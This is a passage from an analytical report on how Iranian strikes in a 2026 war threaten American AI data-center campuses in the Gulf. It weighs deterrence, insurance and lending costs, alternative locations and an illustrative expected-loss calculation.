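By the same figures, 403 weapons got through in less than ten weeks. If Iran had aimed 2% of its fire, or 148 weapons, at one campus, about eight would have got through at the average rate. A campus with its own defenses might stop more of them. Eight drones would not destroy a gigawatt of chips, but they could stop most of the computing if they hit shared power and cooling.

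The research firm DC Byte counted 233 data centers in the Gulf and found in March that the war had affected only a handful, according to Semafor. But Iran had chosen Amazon as a target, and in two days the strikes knocked out three of the company's six availability zones in the region. The regional count therefore understates the risk to an AI campus that Iran has threatened by name, because such a campus is more like Amazon's facilities than the average data center.

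Intercepting 95% of incoming missiles and drones may be good enough for a site whose users can move elsewhere within hours, but it is much less adequate for a cluster that a company can't replace. What a company puts in the building therefore matters as much as the interception rate.

### Shield or target

Some observers thought the Gulf states were also seeking protection through the 2025 deals. If American companies had tens of billions of dollars of equipment in Abu Dhabi, Washington would have a strong reason to defend it, and Iran might hesitate to attack. War on the Rocks, a national security website, compared the strategic weight of racks of chips to that of military bases. But Iran fired at American bases across the Gulf in 2026, so the comparison gives little assurance that the chips would deter an attack.

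Iran also attacked Amazon repeatedly. CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) quotes Andrew Reddie, a professor at Berkeley, as saying that in Iranian eyes the company "might as well have an American flag painted all over it". Kahn reports that the US military used Anthropic's AI model Claude during the strikes on Iran and that Claude runs on Amazon's cloud. It isn't known whether any of that work ran in the buildings Iran hit.

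Iran never hit Stargate UAE, which supporters of deterrence can cite as evidence that it worked. But the site was unfinished and Iran's threat was conditional, so fear of the United States is only one possible explanation. Washington's response also hasn't made data centers off limits. American forces attacked one in Iran, and Iranian state television was still threatening American data centers in October.

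Both sides of the argument cite Taiwan. Soliman uses it as an example of a place where an industry grew stronger under threat, while Brookings uses it to warn that dependence on a concentrated industry abroad can lead to new American security commitments. Any protection Taiwan gets from its chip factories comes partly from China's need for their products, whereas Iran buys nothing from Stargate UAE and would lose little by destroying it.

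American compute probably did more in 2026 to attract fire to particular buildings than to deter it, but it did not bring the war to the UAE. Iran also hit airports, hotels and oil plants, and would have had many targets in the country even without American servers there.

### How long the danger lasts

Davies's horizon of "decades" is reasonable for land, buildings and power lines. A single bad year matters less over that time, but an owner also has to expect more than one crisis. If the chance of a damaging attack were 5% a year, the chance of at least one would be 23% over the five-year life of a set of chips and 64% over 20 years.

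In March *Momentum to invest in Gulf AI data centers*, an assessment by the consultancy DGA Group, predicted that most American and Gulf investors would still see the risk as manageable in the long term. Soliman notes that the Gulf economies recovered from the 2008 financial crisis, the pandemic and earlier regional conflicts, though he accepts that the current attacks are more sustained and more direct. Sons said in June that he expected serious damage to the UAE's business model only if the war went on for a long time, and fighting was still going on in December.

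Others think the danger will persist because of the region's politics. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said the war had "shattered the illusion of long-term stability in the Gulf", according to The Next Web. Jack Kennedy, who leads Middle East risk analysis at S&P Global, said after the June memorandum that renewed escalation would remain likely without a broader agreement, and the ceasefire collapsed within weeks. He had considered such an agreement unlikely and thought it would have to include security guarantees, sanctions relief and acceptance of some Iranian uranium enrichment.

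After a lasting peace settlement, an investor could reasonably assume a much lower yearly risk, but not one as low as people assumed in 2025. Iran has since shown what it is able and willing to hit. It would also keep its missiles and drone workshops, and the campuses would still be minutes away by missile.

### Where else a gigawatt could go

The United States is out of range and is the obvious alternative for American companies, but slow grid connections and local politics cause delays and are serious obstacles to moving the Gulf's gigawatts of data center capacity there. Brookings reports that several states are considering bans on new data centers, that some counties have already imposed them, and that governors are turning to new taxes on data centers' energy use.

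Yet the same paper says that the United States has one of the world's shortest times from application to power. Developers there increasingly build their own power stations beside their data centers to avoid the grid queue, and The Next Web reports that Elon Musk's xAI is spending $2.8 billion on gas turbines. Policy also causes some of the shortage. Latitude Media's *Trump called renewables a security threat* criticizes the administration for opposing renewable energy at home while backing data centers in a war zone.

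The main obstacle to building in Europe is the price of electricity. The Next Web puts industrial electricity at about $0.11 per kilowatt-hour in Gulf markets and $0.25 to $0.40 in parts of Europe. A 1 GW cluster running all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, so its owner would save $1.2 billion to $2.5 billion a year by building in the Gulf instead of those parts of Europe. OpenAI paused a British project over electricity costs. At $0.11, the Gulf has no obvious price advantage over the United States, where industrial customers pay less than $0.10 on average, although a state-backed Gulf campus may pay less than the market rate.

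The war has drawn some interest to Indian data centers. Atalan reports that within a couple of weeks, Gulf clients asked Indian companies for information on up to 500 MW of capacity, slightly more than Saudi Arabia's entire data center capacity. These inquiries may not lead to contracts, and India has its own security problems, having exchanged missile and drone strikes with Pakistan in May 2025.

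Some alternatives to the Gulf have failed for reasons unrelated to missiles. DW reported that a planned $1 billion data center in Kenya fell through in May. No other location offers the Gulf's mix of cheap power, long-term investment and supportive governments at the scale of 5 or 6 GW. But a company could split the work by training models in the United States, serving South Asia from India and keeping a smaller site in the Gulf for local customers.

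### What insurers, lenders and tenants did

Ordinary property insurance usually excludes war, so owners have to buy separate cover. *The cost of ‘war insurance’ in the Gulf has risen 1,900%* (Hoffman, 2026) reports before-and-after prices for this cover from Joe Peiser of the insurance broker Aon.

| | Before the war | Early April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly price of $100 million of war cover | $250,000 | $5 million |
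| Price as a share of the cover | 0.25% | 5% |
| Most cover available for one data center | $3 billion | about $100 million |

Before the war, a developer could have insured one finished building at Stargate UAE for its full announced cost. In April, the largest available policy would have covered about a thirtieth of that cost. For Gulf real estate generally, S&P Global Ratings put war cover at 6 to 8% of a property's value, according to Business Insurance's *Middle East firms rush for war cover* (2026).

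These prices give only a rough idea of the risk insurers saw, because a single war can damage many insured buildings at once and insurers charge extra for the chance of a huge combined bill. Peiser estimated that global insurers already had $50 billion of such policies active in the Middle East at older, lower prices. If any serious hit would use up a whole $100 million policy, an insurer charging a 5% premium would break even with one such hit every 20 years.

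Prices may also have fallen since April, which was a frightening month. But in August, Joe Macejak of the broker Marsh told CNN that some insurers were still uncomfortable with certain risks and that some clients were reconsidering whether to build. MEED's *Insurers will only cover a fraction of war damage* forecast that premiums for oil and gas plants would stay higher for some time and that owners would bear most of the losses.

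Lenders often depend on that insurance. Many loans and leases require the borrower to hold war cover at all times, as Morgan Lewis' *War Insurance in the Middle East* (2026) explains. If an insurer cancels the policy, the borrower can be in breach even if it has suffered no damage. The owner of a $3 billion building who could find only $100 million of cover would need the lender to accept the shortfall.

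In the Gulf such lenders usually have ties to the state. Before the war, Khazna borrowed $2.62 billion for ten years from local banks, according to Zawya's *UAE's Khazna secures $2.62bln facility to expand data centre footprint*. Humain's November 2026 loan came from a state fund. Private lenders were more divided. Fortune's *Gulf private credit opportunities shine amid global volatility* (2026) quotes the lender PFG as saying that some funds had paused and others planned to leave, though PFG had signed two new preliminary loan agreements. The region's private credit market is about $5 billion, too small to finance a gigawatt of data centre capacity.

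Data center companies and their tenants have mostly stayed in the Gulf, often with small commitments. The developer Pure DC paused its Middle East investment decisions, then announced in late April that it had "recommitted" to the region, according to *Drone strikes on data centers spook Big Tech, halting Middle East projects* (2026). The investment firm Brookfield confirmed a $20 billion partnership in Qatar. Fattah and colleagues reported that Amazon would offer up to 50 MW in a new Saudi AI zone by 2028 and that Microsoft planned to open its Saudi cloud region in November. One private equity group was looking for Gulf data centers to buy and later sell at higher prices.

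OpenAI, the largest prospective tenant, had still not signed a lease in Abu Dhabi by mid-September, according to The Wall Street Journal. The missile threat may be part of the reason, but OpenAI has also pulled back from Stargate projects in countries that Iranian missiles can't reach. Winston Ma, an AI investor who teaches at New York University, warned that without long-term commitments from Western cloud companies, the Gulf projects could become "high-tech real estate with empty servers".

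Alhurra, a US-funded broadcaster, found no large-scale retreat of technology investment in July. That is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because Gulf governments often supply the capital and would bear much of the loss if a building were destroyed. Insurers, which have no government to share their losses, cut back the most.

### An illustrative expected loss

The expected loss from attacks is the yearly chance of a damaging attack, multiplied by the share of the cluster it would destroy and by the cluster's value. The inputs below are invented for illustration.

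Suppose a $30 billion cluster is spread evenly across ten buildings and has a 5% chance each year of an attack that destroys two of them. The chance would be 5% if, for example, a war came once in ten years and half of such wars brought a damaging hit on the campus. The expected loss is 0.05 × 0.2 × $30 billion, or $300 million a year, which is 1% of the cluster's value.

| Yearly chance of a damaging attack | 5% of the cluster lost | 20% lost | 50% lost |
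|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $15 million (0.05%) | $60 million (0.2%) | $150 million (0.5%) |
| 5% | $75 million (0.25%) | $300 million (1%) | $750 million (2.5%) |
| 20% | $300 million (1%) | $1.2 billion (4%) | $3 billion (10%) |

The results range from trivial to ruinous, and the inputs in most of the table could reasonably be defended. The top row might suit a well-protected site after a lasting peace, and the bottom row a finished campus under threat during a war. Hardening reduces the share lost in an attack, while diplomacy mainly reduces the chance of one.

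The middle estimate of the expected loss, $300 million a year, is equivalent to paying an extra 3.4 cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity. An owner choosing between the Gulf and an expensive part of Europe might accept that, since the Gulf would still be much cheaper. An expected loss of $1.2 billion a year would cancel the whole saving against a European price of $0.25 per kilowatt-hour. If the alternative is the United States, even a $300 million loss is hard to justify on electricity costs alone.

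Just Security's assumed insurance premium of 0.5% would cost $150 million a year on this cluster. At Aon's April price of 5%, the premium would be $1.5 billion a year, though nobody could have bought that much cover. If April's prices lasted, the economic case for building in the Gulf would be much weaker than Just Security's model suggests.

The sum includes the price of the chips but also leaves out several costs, such as the value of the time the chips would have saved. A company that lost its main training cluster just before finishing a new model could fall months behind its competitors, which might cost it more than the building.

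An average doesn't show how much the losses would vary from year to year. In this example, most years bring no damage and one bad year costs $6 billion. For a Gulf sovereign fund, that would probably also be a bad year for oil. Iran's closure of the Strait of Hormuz cut the export capacity of four Gulf oil producers, including Saudi Arabia and the UAE, by about 6.7 million barrels a day, according to CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI*.

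The sum also excludes deaths and injuries among the people who build and run the site. A finished data center needs relatively few staff, but a campus still expanding may have thousands of construction workers, most of them foreigners living nearby.

An attack could also widen a war. If it destroyed a $30 billion cluster full of American chips, the US president would face strong pressure to retaliate. Any fighting that followed would harm people with no stake in the cluster.

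The owner's accounts would not include most of what Washington might spend to defend the site. A $1 billion Patriot battery that lasted 20 years would cost $50 million a year, before paying its crew or replacing any interceptors. If American taxpayers cover that, the Gulf will look cheaper to an AI company than it is.
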